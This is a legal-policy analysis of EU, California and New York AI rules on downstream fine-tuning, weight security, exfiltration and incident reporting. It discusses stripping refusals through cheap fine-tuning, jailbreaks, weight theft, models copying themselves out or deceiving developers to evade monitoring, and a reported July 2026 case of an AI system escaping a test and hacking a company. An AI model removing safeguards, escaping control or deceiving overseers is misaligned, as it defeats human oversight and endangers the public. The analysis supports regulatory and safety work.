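The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines to fill this gap, under which a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An "indicative criterion" for such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

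Modifiers often don't know how much compute went into training the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

Above the threshold, a new provider normally has to document only its own changes and the data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The new provider must then notify the Commission and meet the full duties to assess and reduce that risk, which include making safeguards hold.

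The Commission justifies this transfer by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. The same reasoning suggests that original providers should answer for small modifications they can foresee. They know that people strip refusals from open-weight models, and although they can't tell who will do it or when, they have no good excuse for leaving it out of their risk assessments.

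When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's tuning service, it isn't obvious which of them modified it. The European Commission would decide such cases individually, but a footnote in its guidelines suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. That favours treating the developer as the modifier, because it keeps the weights. The tuned version would then be another stage of the developer's own model, and the developer's duties would continue however little training the customer paid for.

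The European Commission has described the one-third compute threshold in two ways, and the difference matters when someone strips a model's safeguards. In the Commission's guidelines, exceeding the threshold is one indication of a significant change, and the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that compute isn't the only possible trigger. In the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute.

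Removing a model's refusals may greatly increase its systemic risk without adding to its capabilities. Under the guidelines, someone could therefore argue that a person who publishes a version without the refusals becomes its provider, however little compute the change took. The FAQ rules out that argument. The guidelines are more detailed and should carry more weight, but a small company that read only the FAQ would conclude that it had no duties.

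The Commission warned in the guidelines that its approach might change. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review of compute thresholds was among the year's priorities, though this may refer to the 10²⁵ line rather than the one-third line. The Commission's own page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates them to 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown gives two different 2026 dates, which might suggest a new version, but it describes no change to the one-third line.

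### How little training it takes

A common estimate of the work needed to train a model is six operations per weight for every token of training data. About two of the six process the token, and about four work out how to adjust the weights. Fine-tuning a model with 400 billion weights on 10 million tokens therefore takes about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the Commission's threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or roughly 139,000 times as much. The table applies the same formula to other amounts of training on this model. The first row assumes 50 examples of 500 tokens each, and the third uses the token count of the longest attacks that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried on their much smaller filtered models.

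| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Operations | How many times higher the line is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few dozen examples | 25,000 | 6.0 × 10¹⁶ | 56 million |
| The worked example | 10 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 139,000 |
| As much as the longest attacks on filtered models | 300 million | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 4,600 |
| Enough to reach the line | 1.4 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |

A bigger model needs more operations per token in both the original training and the fine-tuning, so whatever the model's size, a modifier reaches the threshold by using about a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly to treat people who modify small models the same as people who modify large ones.

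These are rough estimates. Going through the examples several times multiplies the total, and some tuning methods need less computation because they adjust only a small set of added weights, but the gap is too large for either to matter much. Editing the weights directly involves no training, so there is almost no computation to count.

Compute is a reasonable guide to whether a modifier has added new abilities or used a lot of new data, which many of a provider's duties concern, but it is a poor guide to whether the safeguards still work. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently meet its compute criterion, and defended the criterion as preparation for larger modifications in future.

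Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't help much. To cover the 10-million-token fine-tuning job, the Commission would have to lower it by a factor of more than 100,000, which would also cover a great many people who fine-tune for ordinary purposes. And a person who privately removes the safeguards from a downloaded copy and keeps it isn't a provider, however much compute they use, because a provider is someone who places a model on the market.

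### A test based on consequences

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose assessing modifications with a test that combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", which checks whether a change introduces new risks or amplifies existing ones. They also draw on failure mode and effects analysis, which ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. Anyone who substantially modified a model would become its provider under the AI Act and its manufacturer under EU product liability law.

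They rank the ways of customising a model from light to heavy, with writing prompts for an unmodified model at the bottom, fine-tuning near the top and distillation above it. The ranking helps show how much of the model's behaviour comes from the customer. But a tuning job that teaches medical vocabulary ranks the same as one that removes refusals, so telling them apart requires something like the consequence scan.

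Hacker and Holweg would also divide the testing. The original developer would test the base model with standard benchmarks and keep a copy of it, and the modifier would test its own version in the setting where people will use it. If the modified model produces something harmful, testers could try the same request on the base model. If the base model behaves properly, they could reasonably attribute the fault to the modification.

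That comparison works less well for safeguards. A base model can pass every standard test and still lose its refusals after very little tuning. The comparison would correctly show that the tuning caused the loss, but not how fragile the developer's refusals had been, which is what Measure 5.1 is about. To find that out, the developer would have to fine-tune the base model and see how much training the refusals survive.

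Consequence scans also make a company's duties harder to predict. A company can calculate its compute before it starts, but it has to carry out a scan to learn the result, and two honest assessors may disagree. A clinic that accidentally weakened a model's refusals could become the provider of a model with systemic risk, and it might not know enough about the original model to repair the damage. Hacker and Holweg suggest joint testing, a database of models and modifications, and simpler compliance for small companies. These measures would help, but the small companies would still be liable for defects.

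People who remove safeguards on purpose are unlikely to scan for the consequences. The proposal would do the most good with businesses that sell or publish modified models under their own names. It could catch versions with their safeguards removed that the one-third threshold misses, if a bad scan result is enough by itself to make a modification substantial.

### Derivatives in California, and New York's allowance

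The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have kept the original developer responsible for many modified copies of a large model. It passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill classed copies of such a model, including some fine-tuned ones, as "covered model derivatives". Someone who fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. The 10-million-token job uses less than a millionth of that computation.

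The bill came closer than the EU Code to distinguishing theft, jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Before training a model, a developer had to have protections against "unauthorized access to, misuse of, or unsafe post-training modifications of" it, although the bill treated all three as matters of cybersecurity. It also defined post-training modification to include the removal of safeguards, and required developers to explain how their tests assessed the risks of such modifications.

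The duty to have these protections covered only derivatives the developer controlled, so not downloaded copies. Other duties had no such limit. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm, and couldn't release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would do so. This could have made an open-weight developer responsible for what strangers did to its model, though only to the extent that reasonable care could have prevented the harm.

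The definition also had an odd gap. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy tuned for a few dollars was neither a derivative nor a new covered model, unless someone had also combined it with other software. This was probably a drafting slip, but it would have left out the cheap tuning that removes refusals. SB 53, which California enacted a year later, has no category of derivatives.

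New York's RAISE Act, another state law on the largest developers, allows for a developer's limited knowledge of models that third parties have modified. This is fair when strangers have downloaded the model, since the developer may never see what they did. It is less justified when the third party is a customer of the developer's own tuning service, because the developer then has the training file, the tuned weights and the logs.

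## Duties to keep the weights secure

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect those models against hackers and physical intruders. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act's duties, including this one, also bind companies that refused to sign the EU Code, such as Meta. Much of the Act's explanation of the security duty is in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps people interpret the law but isn't binding by itself. The recital treats getting round a model's safeguards as a cybersecurity problem, along with break-ins and theft.

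### Remedies that don't stop a jailbreak

Under the European Commission's *Recital 115*, providers should consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, "circumvention of safety measures", cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. The recital suggests securing the weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, for example through operational security, cybersecurity policies, technical solutions and access controls. Jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks both fall under "circumvention of safety measures", so they have separate columns here.

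| Suggested remedy | Leaks and unauthorised releases | Cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft | Prompt jailbreak | Fine-tuning through a paid service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the weights | Helps | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| Securing algorithms | Little effect on leaks of the weights | Helps protect the algorithms | Little effect, though secrecy about filters may slow an attacker | Little effect |
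| Securing servers | Helps | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| Securing data sets | Little effect on leaks of the weights | Helps protect the data from theft and tampering | No effect, unless tampering would have planted a weakness | No effect, with the same exception |
| Operational security and cybersecurity policies | Helps | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| Digital and physical access controls | Helps | Helps | Little effect, though account checks may slow repeated attempts | Helps if the developer vets its customers |
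| "Adequate technical and established solutions" | Depends on the solution | Depends on the solution | Helps if it includes classifiers | Helps if it includes screening of training files |

Most of these remedies restrict access to the weights, which a jailbreak doesn't require. Classifiers could stop a jailbreak, but only the vaguest remedy in the list might include them.

The recital makes more sense if circumvention means only cases like an intruder breaking into a server and switching off the filters, or a thief removing the refusals from a stolen copy of the model. Securing the servers and weights would help against both. But the wording isn't limited to such cases, and the same sentence mentions "malicious use" as well as attacks.

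Jailbreaks are still regulated, because the AI Act separately requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. But providers and officials can confuse jailbreaks with security breaches. A provider could answer an official's question about circumvention by describing its encryption, or an official could treat a jailbreak as proof of poor cybersecurity when nobody had breached the company's network.

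### What Commitment 6 covers

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* separates most of the risks that Recital 115 groups together. Commitment 5, on safety, covers jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, while Commitment 6, on security, covers risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". The drafters cited the recital as a basis for Commitment 6 but not Commitment 5. Their list of things that can create systemic risk also has separate entries for the "adversarial removal of guardrails" and for leakage or theft of the model.

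"Unauthorised access" is still a little loose, because Commitment 6 doesn't limit it to the weights. Someone who chats with a model through a stolen account has unauthorised access to it, and perhaps so does a banned user who returns under another name, but the controls in Appendix 4 are almost all about networks and weights, so they would do little to stop either person. A paying customer who uploads a disguised training file has permission to use the tuning service, so Commitment 5 fits that case better.

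### Whom the security should stop

Each signatory must set a Security Goal, which names the attackers its measures should stop. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes the latter as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company, and who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This description is close to that of the outside attacker in RAND's third level.

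Insiders include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who get hired, and AI models that try to copy themselves out. Accidental leaks also count as insider threats, so the category covers the leakage mentioned in Recital 115.

The minimum leaves out hostile states, but the goal must also cover any other attackers the signatory expects, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do. A company with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that no intelligence service wants its weights. The EU Code doesn't specify a state attacker's budget or team size, though, so the company can largely decide how strong a state to prepare for.

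Appendix 4 lists the controls. The ten professionals might begin by emailing an employee a fake login page. The company should have email filters that catch many such messages, and multi-factor authentication so that a stolen password isn't enough to log in. If the attackers get onto the network anyway, intrusion detection software should alert a security team.

To protect the weights, signatories keep a register of every device and location that stores a copy, encrypt the copies, and decrypt them only into temporary memory. Where appropriate, they also use confidential computing, hardware that shields data even while a processor works on it. They give access only to approved people and programs, and review the list of those approved at least every six months. Copying weights to an unmanaged device sets off an alert, and limits on output rates make it harder to extract the weights through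 software that has access to them.

For insiders, the appendix adds background checks, training and periodic integrity tests. Sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. Signatories also hire people to attempt break-ins, and pay outsiders who find security holes in public-facing systems. (Such a bounty covers software flaws. Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks tested something else.)

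A signatory may replace any of the listed controls with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in its report to the AI Office. It may also phase in the controls as a model becomes more capable.

### When the duty ends

Commitment 6 of the EU Code applies to a model only until its weights are "publicly available for download" or securely deleted. If the Code had applied to Moonshot's Kimi K3, the security duty could have covered its development and the eleven days when it was available only as a hosted model, but nothing afterwards.

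This limit makes sense for theft, because anyone can download the weights. But security also protects models from tampering. Moonshot still runs Kimi K3 for customers, and an intruder who altered the copy on its servers could remove the model's refusals for all of them. Appendix 4 includes measures against sabotage, but these end with the rest of the commitment. The provider may still have to provide some protection under the AI Act itself, because Recital 115 refers to security "along the entire model lifecycle" where appropriate.

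The wording also doesn't specify who must publish the weights for the duty to end. Taken literally, it would let a developer's own security failure end the duty if thieves posted the weights online. That matters little for the posted version, which is no longer secret, but it would matter more if the developer also stopped protecting an unpublished version without refusals. Since "model" can mean a particular version, the more sensible reading is that the duty covers each version until someone publishes it.

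The other limit is that the EU Code exempts models with capabilities "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The argument for this is that a thief would gain little. Without the exemption, a developer might have to pay for confidential computing and staff vetting to protect a model worse than one already available free. Companies also have commercial reasons to guard their weights, whatever the Code requires.

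However, the exemption doesn't specify which capabilities count. A hosted model could be worse than the best downloadable model at nearly everything but better at biology, because the downloadable model's developer had filtered biology out of the training data. The EU Code's aim of reducing systemic risk suggests that the comparison should focus on dangerous capabilities. The drafters could have made this explicit by exempting a model only if a downloadable one matches or exceeds it in every dangerous capability.

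The comparison also applies to each version separately. If refusals or other safeguards make the public version less capable, that version could qualify for the exemption while a version without those safeguards still needs protection.

A hosted model could lose its protection under Commitment 6 within a year of launch because of a competitor's open-weight release, if open-weight models are only four to seven months behind in other capabilities, as AISI found they were on hacking tasks. A stolen copy might do little additional harm by then. But if the developer's newer models are built on the old one, thieves could study its weights for weaknesses they share.

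### "Unreleased" weights in American state laws

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, found that nearly all the frameworks it examined require measures to protect model weights. Unlike the EU Code, the American state laws don't set a minimum level of attacker that developers must defend against. They require large developers to publish a description of their security and then follow it.

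SB 53, as given in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, requires the developer to describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The developer may redact details to protect its cybersecurity, so the public may not learn much. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same clause.

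Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks as identical, but the wording differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A page of general principles might satisfy California but probably not New York. A developer that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California. New York's limit is the same for a first violation but rises to $3 million for later ones.

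Neither state defines "unreleased", so it is unclear whether the term covers models that a company sells through an API without publishing the weights. Companies sell many of the most capable models this way.

Someone could argue that such a model's weights are no longer unreleased once customers can use the model. Both laws require developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a model, and making a model available for customers to use counts as deploying it. The report must include the model's "release date", which could be read as the day customers get access.

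The stronger reading is that "unreleased" weights include those of a model offered only through an API. Both laws define a weight as a numerical parameter in the model, and API customers receive answers, not the parameters. The legislators had also defined "deploy" and could have written "undeployed" if they had meant that. Under the other reading, developers would have to describe how they protect the weights before launch but not after, even though a thief would get the same model either way.

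Companies and analysts seem to share this view. Anthropic, which sells access to Claude without publishing its weights, says its SB 53 framework covers how it protects "model weights", without specifying whether they are released. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also omits the word "unreleased" from its summary of the clause. Neither text would bind a court, and a company accused of leaving out its API models could still argue that the clause doesn't cover them.

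The version of New York's RAISE Act that the State Senate first passed avoided this problem. It covered models "within the large developer's control", which clearly includes a model on the developer's own servers. But it required cybersecurity protections against "unauthorized access to, or misuse of" those models, so it mixed theft with jailbreaks much as Recital 115 does. The amended version removed the mention of misuse but introduced the undefined word.

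The tests give different answers once customers can use a model.

| Where the weights are | EU Code, unless the exemption applies | "Unreleased" means unpublished | "Unreleased" means not yet deployed | Original RAISE test of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the developer, before launch | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| With the developer, which sells API access | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
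| With an outside host that sells API access | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Unclear |
| Published for anyone to download | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Downloaded copies not covered |

Other states' laws may contain the same ambiguity. The Illinois General Assembly copied the clause into SB 315, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to use the same template. According to METR, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor each year from 2028 to check whether they followed the law's framework rules, not whether their models are safe. An auditor may therefore have to decide what "unreleased" covers before any court does.

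"Unauthorized modification" is similarly unclear about fine-tuning. The phrase more naturally refers to an intruder or a rogue employee who changes the weights, because the clause is about cybersecurity practices. But a customer of a tuning service has permission to modify a version of the model, though perhaps not to remove its refusals, so removing them could also be called unauthorized. Cybersecurity practices would do little to stop such a customer.

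### When looking counts as exfiltration

Exfiltration normally means taking data out of a system. The EU Code's glossary defines it more broadly, as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. Under this definition, intruders who open the storage that holds the weights have committed exfiltration even if the security team stops them before they copy anything.

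The definition matters for cases like the October break-ins at Fireworks AI. If any of the incomplete weights the intruders reached belonged to a model that the EU Code covers, the access would probably meet the definition, whether or not they copied anything.

Defining exfiltration this broadly is practical because attackers may delete the logs that would prove they copied something, and a company that waits for proof could lose weeks. The EU Code gives signatories five days to report a serious breach of this kind, so a broad definition gets the AI Office an early warning.

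When the word "exfiltration" covers both access and copying, an official who reads that a company suffered it needs to ask which happened. The company still controls the model if the intruders only had access, but it can't get the weights back if they copied them.

The definition has a drafting problem because "unauthorised" describes other actors but not the model itself. Under a literal reading, a model told by its developer to test or compress its own weights would be exfiltrating itself, since it would need access to them. The drafters can't have intended that, and the Code's rule about interpreting terms by their purpose should prevent it. A model that breaks out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, doesn't meet the definition unless it also reaches its weights or associated assets.

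The American clause has the opposite gap, because it covers modification and transfer but not access. If an intruder runs the model on the developer's machines, bypasses the filters and leaves without changing or copying the weights, he has used a model protected only by its trained refusals. That is much of what he would have gained by stealing it. The EU Code would treat this as exfiltration, but a developer could follow the wording of the American clause without describing any protection against it.

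## Which events must be reported

When someone gets past a safeguard or copies a model's weights, the developer usually finds out before any official does. California, New York and the EU Code all require developers to report some of these events, but they set different deadlines and differ on whether someone must be harmed before a report is due.

### Triggers and deadlines

In California, frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has four clauses:

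- The weights clause covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or exfiltration of them, if it "results in death or bodily injury".
- The catastrophe clause covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- The loss-of-control clause covers loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury.
- The deception clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't apply during a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

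A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

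When a critical safety incident puts people in immediate danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. But this deadline applies only to events that qualify as critical safety incidents. If a developer discovers a user planning an attack with the model's help, the danger is imminent, but the plan probably doesn't qualify because the harm hasn't happened yet.

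New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a broader trigger, the "safety incident". Under the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), this could be a known case of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It could also be one of these events, if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

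- a model doing something by itself that no user had requested
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of the weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, "including controls limiting the ability to modify ..."
- unauthorised use of the model

Large developers would have had 72 hours to report, starting when they learned of the incident or had good reason to believe in one.

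In 2026 New York replaced this definition with California's but kept the 72-hour deadline. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also includes California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Companies will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under Governor Kathy Hochul's memo on the changes, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours would have started when the company determined that an incident had occurred, which would have given companies a reason to delay deciding. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting section of the final law, the 72 hours start either when the company makes that determination or once it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

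Every frontier developer has to report in both states, but the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large ones.

Measure 9.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets four deadlines for signatories to report an incident, depending on what it led to.

| Deadline | What the model's involvement led to |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
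| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights and cyberattacks |
| 10 days | A death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights |

The reporting period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved, even indirectly. A reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. The first report may be incomplete as long as the signatory records what is missing. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

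### Six events under four texts

The table below assumes that the rules cover both the developer and the model, that the developer knows what happened, and that any injury is serious.

| Event | California | New York, as first passed | New York, from 2027 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak yields weapons help, but nobody comes to harm | No | Probably, in 72 hours | No | No |
| A customer removes safeguards through a tuning service, and the developer catches him | No | Probably, in 72 hours | No | No |
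| Someone copies the weights, with no known misuse | No | Very probably, in 72 hours | No | Yes, in 5 days |
| A stranger fine-tunes an open-weight model, and the result causes an injury | Only if the modification was unauthorised, in 15 days | Possibly, in 72 hours | As in California, but in 72 hours | Probably, in 15 days |
| A competitor sends a hosted model millions of queries to train its own | No | Possibly, in 72 hours | No | No |
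| A jailbreak contributes to a chemical attack that kills three people | Probably not, but open to argument; if so, in 15 days | Probably, in 72 hours | As in California, but in 72 hours | Yes, in 10 days |

The first version of RAISE could have covered all six events. The EU Code covers three, and the current state laws cover at most two.

### When nobody comes to harm

California's weights clause covers neither the harmless jailbreak nor the tuning customer, because nobody was injured in either case. The jailbreak user also never touched the weights, though the customer did change a version of them, arguably without authorisation. The catastrophe clause requires harm too. The deception clause doesn't require harm, but it concerns models that deceive their developer, so it doesn't cover a customer who deceives the developer with a disguised training file.

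Under the EU Code, both events are near misses, situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss doesn't require a report by itself, but when a signatory reports a serious incident, it must include any patterns of near misses that seem connected to that incident.

An official might still call a dangerous jailbreak a "serious cybersecurity breach", which would make it reportable within five days. The drafters cite Recital 115 as a basis for the reporting commitment, and that recital treats circumvention of safeguards as a cybersecurity matter. The argument is weak because the two examples in Measure 9.3 are exfiltration and cyberattacks, and a user who rewords a question has done neither. But an official could hardly make the argument if the recital had separated jailbreaks from break-ins.

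The first version of RAISE could require developers to report near misses. A jailbreak could count as unauthorised use or, if it was serious enough, as a critical failure of controls. The developer then had to decide whether the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Usable help with building a weapon that could kill hundreds would meet this test, but a paragraph anyone could find in a textbook probably wouldn't.

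The phrase about controls on modification fits the tuning customer's case well. The controls failed, even if he was caught afterwards. If the developer's screening had rejected his training file, the controls would have worked and there would have been nothing to report.

The competitor's queries are harder to classify because distillation doesn't take the weights. They could have been "unauthorized use" under the first version of RAISE if the developer's terms forbade them. But the developer would also have needed evidence of greater danger, for example that the competitor's model had the same weapons abilities and fewer safeguards. The queries would not qualify as a catastrophic risk under California's law, because answering a competitor's questions is not one of the three things a model must do to create one. This would be true even if the developer presented its lost trade secrets as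 property damage, which under the law includes damage to intangible property.

The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's systems broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face fits none of the six cases, but it shows the same difference between the EU and California rules. The EU Code lists cyberattacks, so a serious one must be reported within five days even if nobody is injured. In California, a break-in without injuries would be reportable only under the deception clause, which would depend on whether the systems deceived OpenAI and on what the test was designed to provoke.

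### Stolen weights

Suppose a developer discovers on 3 March that thieves have copied its weights, and learns on 10 June that someone has used the stolen copy to injure a person.

Under the first version of RAISE, the report would have been due by 6 March if the theft increased the risk of critical harm, which is easy to show for a model that can help with weapons. The EU Code's deadline is 8 March. New York's amended law gives the developer until 13 June and California's until 25 June, because in both states the theft becomes a critical safety incident only when it results in an injury. Until then, the 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, for the same reason.

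The developer may also never learn of the injury. It receives no logs from a stolen copy, and the injured person may not know which model the attacker used. To apply the condition, the developer must therefore judge how serious the harm is and also trace it back to a theft, possibly months later and with very little evidence.

The EU Code is clearer, but a signatory could argue that it leaves out most ordinary thefts. Measure 9.3 applies when the "involvement" of a model leads to a breach, and a model that thieves copy from a disk is the target of the breach rather than its cause. The drafters can't have meant to exclude these thefts, because their definition of exfiltration includes transfer by an "unauthorised actor" as well as by the model itself.

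The other, more serious objection is that Commitment 9 is about "serious incidents", and a theft that has led to nothing yet doesn't clearly qualify. The Code's glossary gives the AI Act's definitions priority over the Code's, and the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or disruption of critical infrastructure. Still, the Code names exfiltration and sets a five-day deadline for reporting it, so a signatory that relied on this objection to keep quiet would be taking a considerable risk.

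The security duty in Commitment 6 ends when a better model is available to download. The reporting commitment has no such exemption, so a signatory might have to report the theft of a model that Commitment 6 no longer required it to protect.

When an outside host holds the weights, as Fireworks AI did, the developer depends on the host to tell it about a break-in. The five days to report it start only when the developer finds out, and Measure 9.3 sets no deadline for the host.

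### An injury from a tuned open-weight model

California's weights clause covers "unauthorized" modification that results in injury, so whether a developer must report an injury can depend on the model's licence. If the licence allows any change, someone who fine-tunes the model is authorised to do so, and the developer has nothing to report. If the licence forbids removing safeguards, the same injury may be reportable. This gives developers an incentive to write more permissive licences, which could reduce their reporting duties.

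The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked for a statement that a frontier developer's duties don't extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified, in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The enacted definitions contain no such exclusion.

New York's allowance for what a developer doesn't know about modified models was a smaller concession. It comes from Hochul's memo, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, but isn't in the final reporting section. That section doesn't prevent a developer from explaining what it doesn't know, and the developer can amend its report later.

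The EU Code requires signatories to report a serious injury within 15 days if their model was at least indirectly involved, even if someone else tuned it. Signatories must look for such cases in police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and tell downstream modifiers how to contact them. These are realistic ways to find out about injuries involving a model that strangers run on their own machines. California's weights clause sets a lower threshold for harm, since any bodily injury is enough.

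The first version of RAISE might have applied because it mentioned malicious use of the weights. But the injury would have had to be evidence of an increased risk of harm to 100 or more people, and many single injuries wouldn't be.

### Three deaths after a jailbreak

California requires developers to report a single injury caused by stolen model weights, but may not require them to report three deaths after a jailbreak. A jailbreak doesn't involve access to the weights, so the deaths would have to fall under the clause on catastrophic risk, which covers incidents with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

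Another reading of the catastrophe clause would cover attacks that kill 50 people or fewer. The figure of 50 is part of the definition of the risk, and the clause itself requires only "harm". On this reading, if a model helped with a chemical weapon that killed three people but might easily have killed a hundred, the risk materialised. The legislators wrote "death or bodily injury" in two other clauses and could have written "the death of more than 50 people" here if they had meant it.

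The committee's September analysis somewhat supports this view. It mentions "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of an incident to report urgently, without requiring that anyone had died. But the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the final votes, describes reportable incidents as ones that "have materialized".

The narrower reading seems more natural, because a risk that more than 50 people will die or be seriously injured materialises when that many people are harmed, not when three die. The bioweapon example is also less helpful than it looks, because the committee had used the same words in July, when it was proposing broader triggers. But the wording leaves enough doubt that a cautious developer would report the deaths anyway, since the report is short and confidential and a large developer that guesses wrong could pay up to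 $1 million.

The loss-of-control clause probably doesn't cover jailbreaks. The committee's analysis uses the phrase for models that operate without a human overseer's direct control, and a jailbroken model is doing what its user wants. But the law doesn't define the phrase, so someone could argue that a developer has lost control of a model that does what it was trained to refuse.

Whether the catastrophe clause applies also depends on the kind of help. If the man who wanted to break into a hospital's network succeeded and three patients died, the clause would probably not apply on either reading, because it counts only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and he was directing this one himself. The same would be true if 60 patients died. The clause might apply if he had left an AI agent to carry out the attack by itself.

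The EU Code requires a report on the three deaths within ten days in both examples. The hospital attack could require a report sooner, within five days as a cyberattack or within two if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Signatories must also explain which safeguards failed or were circumvented, so the final report should make clear that someone used a jailbreak.

### How the harm conditions entered the state laws

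California's bill originally made any theft of weights reportable. The committee's July 2025 analysis describes the bill as it stood on 8 July and the changes that its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had agreed to make. Those changes would have widened reporting further by adding the 24-hour rule and a duty to report when a model first crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds, and by lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50.

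By 5 September the bill had moved the other way.

| Subject | July text with the agreed changes | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of weights | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer outside a test | Always reportable | Only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
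| A model crossing a danger threshold for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Cyberattacks that count towards catastrophic risk | Those a model conducts or assists | Those it conducts without meaningful human oversight |

The catastrophe clause hardly changed, but the definition of catastrophic risk did. Under the July version, a model that helped a person with a cyberattack could have created a catastrophic risk, so the hospital example might have counted if enough people had died.

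The September analysis attributes all the amendments to "opposition concerns", including the one that limits some reportable incidents to those that "actually result in harm". It doesn't identify who asked for that limit. In the letter it quotes, industry associations object to other parts of the reporting duty. They thought the 15-day deadline was too rigid, because a company might not know all the facts by then, and wanted at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty.

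New York's bill reached the same wording through different revisions. An earlier State Senate print defined a safety incident as one of the four kinds of event plus evidence of increased risk. The version that passed in June 2025 added known cases of critical harm as a separate trigger for reporting, without making harm a condition for every report.

Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, around 19 March, so the broader trigger may formally have applied for about a week. The amending bill, as published by the New York State Senate, repeals the whole article and replaces it with a text that contains California's four clauses.

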